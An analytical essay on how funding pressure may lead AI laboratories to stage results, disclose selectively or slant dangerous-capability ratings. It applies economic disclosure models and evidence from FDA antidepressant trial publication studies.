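# How funding pressure shapes the scientific successes and safety claims of AI laboratories

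## Background: who funds AI laboratories and what the laboratories publish

AI laboratories are companies that develop large AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The work is so expensive that OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 asking outside investors for money, and few of those investors can judge a result in mathematics or biology. The laboratories also publish much of what the public knows about how dangerous their models are, so their need for money could affect both their scientific announcements and their safety reports.

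In November 2026 OpenAI described the biological abilities of one model, GPT-6.2, in two publications. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report dated 17 November, covers tests for two levels of biological danger. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, an announcement dated 24 November, presents new proteins that bound their targets in the laboratory. The safety report was relevant to officials worried about biological weapons, and the announcement to investors looking for signs of progress.

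### Terms

A *legible win* is a result whose importance outsiders can recognise without being able to judge the work behind it. If a laboratory's model settled a question that mathematicians had been trying to answer for 150 years, for example, hardly any investor could follow the proof, but anyone could look up how long the question had been open.

*Staging* means choosing, resourcing, timing or framing a result for its effect on an audience. A laboratory stages a result if it gives a team extra computing power because the problem is famous, or holds a finished proof until the week before it meets investors. Delaying the proof does not affect whether it is correct.

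*Selective disclosure* means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. If a laboratory runs ten tests of its safeguards, three go badly, and it publishes only the other seven, every published number is accurate but the reader is still misinformed. The missing item is often the *denominator*, the number of attempts behind a reported number of successes. OpenAI did supply one for its protein work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs in the first laboratory round bound their targets.

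A *safety claim* is a developer's public statement about how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. Developers make such claims to shareholders as well as regulators. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Developers base many of these claims on *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two GPT-6.2 models, could carry out alone. Sequitur ran the tests in simulation and with harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones.

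A developer reports a model's test results and safeguards in a *system card*, a document published with the model. In the GPT-6.2 card, biological capabilities take up pages 7 to 22. Some items in a card serve purposes other than informing its first readers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that many items "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong", which is a legal reason for including them.

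A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI names its thresholds High and Critical. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" the product as High in biology and chemistry, and it activated the matching safeguards. Both GPT-6.2 models are also rated High in those fields, and Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and decides the results, so a rating is partly a measurement and partly a judgement by an interested party.

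*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. For example, if 30 of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise using only the internet, and 45 of another 100 complete it using the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model can score very well on an examination and still provide no uplift if the novices could have found the same help online.

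### What to show, what to study, what to disclose

Money could influence a laboratory at several points, and the damage differs from one to the next.

AI laboratories choose which of their finished results to promote. For the launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI chose office work. The launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has headings for professional outputs, computer use, coding, cybersecurity and safety, but none for biology, which got its own announcement a week later. Such choices can give outsiders a lopsided picture of what a company mostly does, but they need not mislead anyone about danger, provided the safety report is complete.

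Deciding what to study happens earlier and leaves fewer traces. It determines which problems get staff and computing power, which dangers the laboratory tests for, and how hard it tries. *Elicitation* is the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance in a test. With little elicitation, a capable model can look harmless, and the laboratory can report the low score in good faith. Even a well-meant test can rest on too little data. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a given hypothesis. The test uses only 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a handful of lucky guesses could noticeably change the score.

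Most worries about safety reports concern the stage after the evidence exists, when a laboratory decides what to disclose and can knowingly mislead. But a laboratory that never runs an unwelcome test has no results from it to withhold. Its internal files will match its publications, and comparing them will reveal nothing about the question it avoided.

### Who the laboratories are writing for

Investors want to know whether future profits will justify today's share price, but nobody can tell them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, a comment quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* attributed the sharp price swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would become. When investors have so little evidence about future profits, solving a famous problem is at least a sign that the technology is still improving.

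Customers want to know whether a model will do their work and at what price. They can judge this better than investors because they can try the model. A company that has run a model on its own contracts for a month has less need for headlines about scientific results, such as those about proteins. This matters for OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November that sales to businesses now bring in most of its revenue.

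Recruits want to know whether a laboratory is ahead of its rivals, and some want to know whether it is careful. Many can judge the science directly. A mathematician considering a job offer, for example, can read a proof that an investor could not follow. Laboratories therefore have a motive for spectacular research besides raising money, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular announcement was made because of investors.

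Governments want to know what a model could do in the wrong hands and whether the safeguards hold. To judge that, they need to know how many tests were run and how many failed, which an advertiser would leave out. Governments are also customers with unusual powers. The Pentagon, for example, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February 2026, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* lists the dispute among the possible obstacles to the company's share offering.

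A laboratory cannot publish a result for officials without shareholders seeing it too. When OpenAI publishes a High rating in biology, for example, the two groups may draw opposite conclusions about whether it is good news.

### The funding record to December 2026

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at $852 billion. Within weeks, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the company might delay the offering because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By mid-September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", though Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that the markets were not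 the reason for the delay.

OpenAI turned to private investors instead. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Interest fell short, and by 1 December the company had cut its targets to at most $20 billion and $1.25 trillion and moved the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised by then at about $11 billion and OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. The reduced valuation is still almost 50% higher than the June figure, but OpenAI needs new money to cover its losses and had to lower its valuation to attract investors.

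The autumn fall in AI shares made that harder. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026), linked OpenAI's trouble to a steep drop in October, competition from Anthropic's offering for the same investors, and falling prices for tokens, the units of text by which laboratories charge. Token prices had dropped 35% since the end of June.

Anthropic went public during the same period. It had raised $65 billion earlier in the year at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the blog post *Anthropic confidentially files S-1 with SEC*, and it filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June. On 19 November it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, although some investors were nervous about market volatility and a possible AI bubble. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, as ABC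 News reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A falling market therefore cannot fully explain OpenAI's difficulties.

Anthropic was not short of cash either, and its funding pressure comes from future spending commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the registration document for the company's public offering that it had raised $141 billion over its life and still held $131 billion, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. If Anthropic had kept all the proceeds of the offering, in which existing shareholders were also selling, its cash would have covered about a quarter of that commitment.

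Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to direct the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. A single special share gives a company formed by the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, and a low share price makes raising the next $100 billion more expensive. Before the shares had traded for a day, SAN forecast that pressure would come from comparisons with competitors, and that analysts might mark Anthropic down as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model first.

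Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so it has no funding rounds to list. Google spends up to 15% of its revenue on research and development, according to SAN, whereas Anthropic reports spending almost all of its revenue that way and expects the share to fall to 65% in the coming years. A laboratory inside a profitable company can draw on income from the parent's other businesses. The executives who set its budget can also ask to see failed runs, which outside investors cannot do, so a success that is easy to understand from outside should influence them less. The laboratory still competes with other divisions for money, and its parent has a share price to support. Even Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, as Axios reported in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Still, if Google DeepMind leaves the same things out of its safety reports as OpenAI does,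 a shortage of cash is unlikely to be the main cause.

OpenAI was raising money or preparing a listing for most of the second half of 2026, so almost any announcement it made then would have coincided with fundraising. It announced its protein designs while its private round was well short of the target, but that timing alone is very weak evidence that funding pressure shaped the announcement.

### A test for distortion

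*Funding pressure* means the effect on a laboratory's choices of its need to raise money or support its valuation. *Distortion* is a gap between what a laboratory's evidence shows and what its safety claim conveys. The gap can run either way, since a company might understate a danger to keep a product on sale or overstate one to make the product sound powerful. To show that funding pressure caused a distortion, one has to establish four things:

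1. The laboratory held the evidence when it made the claim.
2. The evidence bore on that claim.
3. The laboratory omitted the evidence or slanted it.
4. Funding pressure explains the omission or slant better than secrecy, hazard or haste.

Outsiders seldom see all the evidence a laboratory had, so they depend on leaks, court files, regulators or outside testers. It is easier to judge whether a result is relevant to a claim. A poor coding score, for example, has no bearing on a claim about biological weapons. A laboratory can slant its evidence by leaving results out, but also by presenting the best of twenty runs as typical, or by putting a bad result in an appendix and a reassuring sentence in the summary.

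The strongest objection to confidently blaming funding pressure for gaps in what a laboratory publishes is that the gaps may have other causes. A laboratory may be keeping a method from competitors, or withholding details that would help someone do harm, which in biology is often a good reason. It may also have been short of time, an explanation that is easy to underrate. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received access on 26 October, shared preliminary findings on 30 October and submitted a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days after the final report. A gap in a system card written on that schedule may mean only that nobody had time to fill it. Investors may be the reason for the hurry, but showing this requires evidence that fundraising set the launch date.

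Anthropic's registration document is a fair test of the method. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If that is right, Anthropic knew of a danger relevant to investors and described it weakly in a document meant to sell shares. But the slant is open to dispute, because Nolan based a news story on the same filing's warning about humanity. The motive is also unclear. Mowshowitz calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", and lawyers' habits could weaken the wording even at a company that didn't need money. To attribute the wording to funding, one would want a comparison, such as an internal draft that put the danger more strongly, or a franker statement from the same months to readers who were not buying shares.

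## What economic theory predicts about selective disclosure

When a safety report lacks an expected result, readers have to decide what the omission means. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the early 1980s. In their models, a seller knows something about a product, can prove it, and chooses whether to disclose it. The models give exact conditions under which buyers can infer what a silent seller is hiding. Related models explain how the need to impress investors can damage a company's work even when investors believe nothing false.

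### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Every vague statement earns the lowest price consistent with it, so the seller does best to state the exact number.

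With many sellers, the same result arrives in steps, a process economists call unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, imagines students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The rest average 2.9, so outsiders assume that anyone who stays silent has a 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then benefit from revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among the silent drops to 2.45, so students above 2.45 reveal theirs too, and this continues until only the very weakest stay silent.

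In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved the result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. In equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer, because the buyer assumes that anything missing is as unfavourable as it could be. The proof requires a strong condition, which Milgrom stated explicitly. The buyer must be able to check each piece of data and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card can seldom check whether the laboratory has reported everything it knows.

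Grossman asked whether laws that compel disclosure add anything to laws against lying. His result implies that disclosure laws add nothing where buyers can easily check claims. Anyone who wants to require AI laboratories to publish their test results therefore needs to explain why unravelling would fail. Economists have found two main reasons.

### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of publishing. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing costs 0.1 on the same scale. A firm at the threshold quality, T, does equally well by publishing, which earns it T − 0.1, or by staying silent, which earns it T/2, the average quality of silent firms. T is therefore 0.2. Firms below 0.2 stay silent, and investors value each of them at 0.1. That value is right on average, but investors cannot tell a firm at 0.19 from one at 0.01. If publishing costs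 0.5 or more, no firm publishes.

The cost of disclosure may be an auditor's fee or the harm done when competitors learn something useful. *Essays on Disclosure*, a later survey by Verrecchia (2001), calls the loss of proprietary information arguably the most compelling of these costs. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) reports from earlier work that firms withhold more as the cost rises and less as the information becomes more precise, because hiding a precise result hurts the firm's valuation more. A laboratory could therefore omit a noisy test with 21 questions with less harm to its valuation than if it omitted a decisive one.

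### When nobody knows whether a result exists

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers also withhold information that competitors could not use. In Smith's account of the model, managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose again that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and that a firm holds a result with probability p. Firms with results below some level x stay silent. The silent group then contains a share 1 − p of all firms that have no result, with an average quality of ½, and a share p·x that are hiding a poor one, with an average quality of x/2. Investors value a silent firm at the average for the whole group:

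V = [(1 − p)·½ + p·x·(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

A firm whose result is exactly x must be indifferent between speaking and silence, so V = x. That gives p·x² + 2(1 − p)·x − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Probability that a firm holds a result | Silent below | Silent firms per 100 | Of these, hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32 | 22 |
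| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 9 |

At p = 0.5, investors value each of the 71 silent firms at 0.41, which is the right price on average. The 50 firms with nothing to report are worth 0.5 on average, so they are undervalued, and the firms with the worst results gain at their expense.

Raising p, the probability that a firm has a result, from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changes how many firms hide one. But the hidden results are worse, and two thirds of the silent firms are now hiding one, compared with fewer than a third before. An official who can establish that a laboratory almost certainly ran a test should therefore take the test's absence from the report much more seriously, even without knowing the result. A public register of the tests a laboratory had run, even without scores, would restore most of the unravelling.

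Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly hold the information, and Dye's model where outsiders cannot be sure they do, as with drug trials that finish at unpredictable times. Both models are needed for AI laboratories. If a laboratory's own policy requires a certain test before launch, p, the probability that it has the result, is close to 1, and only a disclosure cost can excuse leaving the result out. Outsiders cannot sensibly estimate p for an experiment that the laboratory never announced.

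### Reporting the best of several attempts

A laboratory can also publish a true result without saying how many results it chose from. Milgrom analysed a case in which a buyer has time to look at only a few of a salesman's observations. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer, who knows how many there were, discounts them accordingly. Readers of AI announcements usually cannot verify the total, a case Milgrom mentioned but did not explore.

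Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a model's score by an amount that depends on the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the model's true average, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. Suppose a model averages 70 points on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 2. A laboratory that runs it ten times and reports the best score will publish about 73.1 on average. The same arithmetic applies when a company privately tests several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes only the highest-scoring one.

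A reader who knows there were ten runs can subtract 3.1 points. Even a rough count helps a lot, because mistaking twenty runs for ten causes an error of only a third of a standard deviation, while mistaking ten runs for one causes an error almost five times as large.

A reader who knows how many runs were made can even gain from selection. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the best observations from a larger batch with the same number of random ones. With normal noise, the selected observations are always more informative. In the ten-run example, a single random run has a standard deviation of 1 (in units of the run-to-run variation), while the best of ten has a standard deviation of 0.59. After subtracting 1.54, the reader has a better estimate than a random run would have given. *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, from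 the University of Copenhagen, gives the example of an examiner who lets a candidate pick the questions from a larger batch. A poor answer is then strong evidence that the candidate knows little. Publishing all ten runs would still be better, because their average has a standard deviation of 0.32.

With other kinds of noise, selection makes the evidence worse. When noise adds to a fixed true quality, selection helps if the logarithm of the reverse hazard rate is concave (its slope keeps falling) and harms if it is convex. The reverse hazard rate is the density of a score divided by the probability of scoring no higher. An early draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) identifies one cause of harm as a distribution with thick tails, where extreme luck is fairly common. Selection also harms when the noise is exponential, which has a long upper tail. The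 best of ten runs then varies about 24% more than a single run, so even a reader who subtracts the right amount to correct for selection ends up with a poorer estimate.

The outcomes of attempts at scientific discovery probably have longer tails than benchmark scores. A thousand runs at an open problem may produce 999 failures and one proof. The proof is as correct as one found on the first try, but it is a poor guide to how the model will do on the next problem unless the laboratory also publishes the failures.

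### Wasted effort when nobody is fooled

The models so far hold the firm's quality fixed and vary only its reporting. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) lets managers change the business itself. They give up good investments to raise current earnings, hoping that the stock market will overestimate the firm. The market expects this and corrects for it, so the share price is right, but the managers still give up the investments.

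A hypothetical example shows why laboratories cannot stop inflating their benchmark scores, even when investors expect it. Suppose each extra point on a benchmark adds $2 billion to a laboratory's valuation. The laboratory can gain points by moving staff from more useful work, and gaining a points this way costs it a²/5 billion dollars. It will continue until the next point costs as much as it brings in, which happens at five points and a total cost of $5 billion. Investors can work this out too, so they subtract five points from whatever score they see. The laboratory has then spent $5 billion without raising its valuation. If it stopped, it would save the $5 billion, but investors would still subtract five points and undervalue it by $10 billion.

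Staging could work the same way. Investors may know that a laboratory chose a problem because it was famous, and discount the result. The laboratory must still solve famous problems, because investors would take a lack of such results as a sign of weakness. Evidence that investors discount these announcements therefore doesn't show that the announcements are harmless.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied a related problem inside organisations, where most employees have several tasks and some are hard to measure. If a researcher can spend a week either raising a benchmark score or looking for ways around a safeguard, and the employer pays only for the score, the safeguard gets less attention. Even if the score reflects real progress, pursuing it may crowd out something more important. This explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when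 it has a good measure of output and employees respond strongly to incentives, whereas economists had usually recommended stronger performance pay wherever output could be measured well.

Share prices can affect a whole company much as wages affect a researcher. In Aghion and Stein (2008), a firm chooses between growth and profit margins, and its strategy interacts with whichever of the two the stock market is emphasising. According to *Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), a manager who expects to be able to publish results for one division will move too many resources into it. At an AI laboratory, that division might be a team working on mathematics or protein design. Its results are easy to publish, whereas a year spent establishing that a safeguard works may produce nothing an investor would notice.

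A laboratory that discloses every result can also influence rational readers through the design of its tests. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are real breakthroughs, and investors will fund a model if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being one. The laboratory designs a test that every breakthrough passes, along with a quarter of the ordinary models. Forty models pass, and half of them are breakthroughs, so rational investors fund all forty even though they know the test's design and see every result. A perfect test would have won funding for only twenty.

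### Two audiences that want different things

Investors and officials may read the same danger rating in opposite ways. In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) studied a firm that also has two audiences. The firm knows more about its prospects than outsiders do, and it raises money under a contract that a competitor can also see. What the competitor infers from the contract changes how it acts, which affects the firm's profits. They found that, in the equilibria they considered reasonable, the outcome maximises the firm's expected profits before it pays its investors, averaged over the private information it might have.

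The effects of disclosure on firms' valuations roughly cancel out because investors pay the right price on average. If strong and weak firms both stay silent, investors undervalue the strong ones and overvalue the weak ones by amounts that cancel out. The effects of the competitor's reaction don't cancel out, so they determine whether openness is profitable.

Suppose that half of all new models have a certain dangerous capability, and that a regulator will impose restrictions costing a laboratory $10 billion if it is confident enough that the laboratory's model has it. If all laboratories stay silent, the regulator can only be 50% sure about any model. When it needs to be 60% sure to act, silent laboratories pay nothing, while laboratories that always disclose pay $10 billion half the time. When it needs to be only 40% sure, silent laboratories pay every time, and open ones still pay half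 the time. In this example, disclosure saves laboratories money only if the regulator would restrict silent ones. Smith describes a similar pattern in a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton, in which a firm faces a possible new competitor. The firm discloses fully when the competitor will probably enter the market regardless, but may withhold information when the competitor's decision depends on what the firm discloses.

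A second audience also makes nondisclosure harder to interpret. Smith cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news makes an outside party more likely to take an action that harms the firm. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate values. If AI laboratories behave like this, a missing biology result could be too weak to show investors or too alarming to show officials. Grossman's buyer knows that the box holds fewer apples than he hoped, but an official reading a safety report would not know whether the missing result was weak or alarming.

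A firm's claims can be more credible when it makes them to two audiences that react differently. Verrecchia's survey covers several models of this situation in which nobody can check the claims. In these models, the added credibility is not enough for the firm to reveal everything. A laboratory that exaggerates a danger to excite investors also invites regulation, so investors have some reason to take the claim seriously.

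### Illustration: reports near a capability threshold

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when a laboratory would overstate a danger, understate it, or report a score just below a threshold. Suppose a test measures a dangerous capability from 0 to 100, and a reported score of 60 obliges the laboratory to adopt expensive safeguards. Its honest estimate is q and it reports r. The calculation has four other quantities:

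- Each reported point adds b = $30 million to the laboratory's valuation.
- Each reported point brings k = $10 million of trouble with regulators.
- Reporting 60 or more costs F = $500 million in safeguards and delay.
- Slanting the report costs (s/2)(r − q)², with s = $10 million, because a large slant needs more contrived testing and carries more risk of exposure.

The laboratory chooses r to maximise (b − k)·r − (s/2)(r − q)², minus F if r is at least 60. Away from the threshold, its best report is

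r* = q + (b − k)/s

With these figures, the lab overstates by two points. If regulators cost it $50 million a point, it would understate by two points. If b and k were equal, it would be honest.

Near the threshold, the laboratory compares reporting r* with reporting just under 60. Reporting r* gains it (s/2)(r* − 60)² before subtracting the safeguards' cost, F, so it reports just under 60 if r* exceeds 60 by less than √(2F/s), which is 10 points here. All laboratories with honest scores from 58 to 68 therefore report just under 60, and no laboratory reports a score between 60 and 70. For example, a laboratory with an honest score of 50 reports 52, one with 66 reports just under 60, understating its score by about six points, and one with 75 reports 77.

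Officials could correct a constant two-point exaggeration by subtracting two, but they cannot correct the pile-up of reports just under the threshold of 60, because those reports come from laboratories with quite different honest scores. If honest scores are spread evenly, the average honest score behind these reports is 63. Laboratories don't need to invent numbers to lower their scores, since weak elicitation is enough.

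Funding pressure can lead a laboratory to exaggerate a danger or play it down, so knowing that it needs money is not enough to predict which it will do. If a laboratory badly needs to impress investors, b rises. At $80 million a point, the laboratory at 66 would stop hiding and openly report 73. But if the safeguards would delay a launch on which a funding round depends, F rises. At $2 billion, laboratories with honest scores as high as 78 would report just under 60. If investors treated the rating itself as an achievement, as they might treat OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity, the reward for crossing the threshold could exceed the cost, and reports would cluster just above it.

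### Predictions and doubtful assumptions

The models give at least five predictions that evidence could contradict:

1. Unfavourable results go missing more often from tests that outsiders don't know about than from tests they do. Checking this requires a list of tests from someone other than the company.
2. Headline scores fall when independent testers repeat the test, and fall furthest where attempts are cheap and luck can be extreme.
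3. Laboratories move staff and computing power towards legible wins when they need money, even if investors discount those wins. The announcements would be accurate, so the evidence would have to come from budgets and staffing.
4. Reported danger levels cluster just below thresholds that trigger expensive duties, and don't cluster at round numbers that trigger nothing.
5. A laboratory describes the same capability more strongly to investors than to officials only if it expects each group to ignore the other's documents.

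If funding pressure causes these patterns, they should be weaker at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI, and stronger in the months before a laboratory sells shares.

Several assumptions behind these predictions fit AI laboratories poorly. Unravelling, for example, requires claims that somebody can check. Grossman contrasts a seller who promises ten oranges with one who promises that a product will "make the buyer happy". A statement that safeguards reduce a risk to an acceptable level is closer to the second promise. Even a test score is harder to check than a count of oranges, because it depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities.

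The basic models also assume that the firm already has its information, whereas a laboratory decides what to find out. Verrecchia's survey mentions work by Matthews and Postlewaite in 1985 on how a duty to report affects a manager's incentive to gather information. A laboratory could comply with a rule to publish every dangerous-capability evaluation by running fewer of them. Outside testers may not solve this. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can lead a firm to reveal less and leave the reader worse off. When concealment is costly, outside information can encourage the firm to reveal more. Outside testing should therefore work better alongside penalties for hiding results.

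Verrecchia thought the "thorniest problem" with the early models was that they assume managers care only about the current share price. But one reason he gives for why managers might do so is that the firm plans to issue more shares. The assumption therefore fits OpenAI in late 2026 better than it fits most companies. It fits Anthropic less well because Anthropic's trust has power over the board.

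Real managers are also more forthcoming than the theory predicts. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary-disclosure models cannot account for how often companies forecast bad news. Smith's possible explanations include fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for candour. AI laboratories publish a system card with each major model, so readers who catch a laboratory hiding a result can distrust its next card, but this is a weaker deterrent when the laboratory is less likely to be caught.

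Finally, in these models disclosure can hurt the firm but not the public. A laboratory that withholds a hazardous biological result for safety therefore looks the same as one that withholds it to protect its valuation.

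## What drug companies published compared with what regulators saw

Outsiders who suspect a company of withholding results usually can't find out what it withheld. Prescription drugs in the United States are an exception. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale there, receives many results that companies never publish. Researchers have obtained parts of its files and compared them with what companies told doctors and investors.

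### Why drug trials allow a direct measurement

A company that wants to use a trial in an application must register it with the FDA and submit a protocol. The protocol specifies the method of analysis and the primary outcome, which is the result that will decide whether the drug worked. When the company applies for approval, it must report the primary outcome using the specified method and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The company therefore cannot drop a failed trial from the file or switch to a better-looking outcome.

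The file gives researchers a full count of the trials and an independent verdict on each. The FDA therefore knows whether a result exists, which is uncertain in Dye's model, but a doctor who reads only journals may not know that a trial took place.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used FDA reviews to check the published evidence on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Erick Turner, the lead author, had previously reviewed drugs for the FDA. The team identified 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients and searched for a journal article on each. When they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

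| FDA's reading | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as favourable despite the FDA's reading | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The questionable group includes trials that missed their primary outcome but had significant results on several secondary ones. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful, whereas the FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials successful.

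In the 11 trials that journal articles presented as favourable, contrary to the FDA's reading, the drug had not significantly beaten placebo on the primary outcome. Each article highlighted a different, positive result. Nine omitted the primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence. This required no falsification, because a trial that measures depression in several ways has several chances of producing a good result. The same problem arises in AI benchmarks when a lab reports the best of ten results.

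Turner and colleagues also measured how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefits. They used Hedges's g, which is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation among patients. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

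Missing trials explain only part of that inflation. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the overall average by about 0.06, from 0.31 to 0.37. The other 0.04 arose because journals reported larger effects, on average, than the FDA saw for the same trials. Requiring companies to publish something about every trial would not have removed that difference.

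All 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, a later analysis of 522 published and unpublished trials, found the same for all 21 drugs it covered, with mostly modest effects. Trials of a modestly effective drug often fail by chance. The typical trial in the 2008 study had about 150 patients. If half of them took the drug, the measured effect had to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant. The true average was about 0.31, so roughly half the trials should have failed. Even if the true effect had been the 0.41 reported in journals, about 30% should have failed. Only 6% of the published trials were reported as failures, so even without seeing an FDA file, a careful reader could have suspected that results were missing.

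Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the 23 trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in combined form. Journal editors had a reputation for preferring good news. According to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* (2008), the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that it had made a conscious effort since 2002 to publish more negative trials, and that a third of the trials it published in 2003 were negative. Turner's study shows that the companies held relevant evidence and that the public record omitted or slanted it, which covers three of the four points needed to blame funding pressure for a distortion, but it doesn't establish the fourth, motive.

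### Newer antidepressants

Fourteen years later, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Median patients per trial | 147.5 | 439.5 |
| Positive by the FDA's reading | 51% | 50% |
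| Other trials published without a favourable slant | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 11% comes from counting 4 of 37 older trials, whereas the 2008 article gave 3 of 36. By either count, companies had become much more open about failure. The inflation of the effect size had also halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it fell to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. That near-zero result makes the companies look better than they should, because the FDA approves doses partly for their success in trials, so leaving out the other doses removes many of the failures that a company might want to hide.

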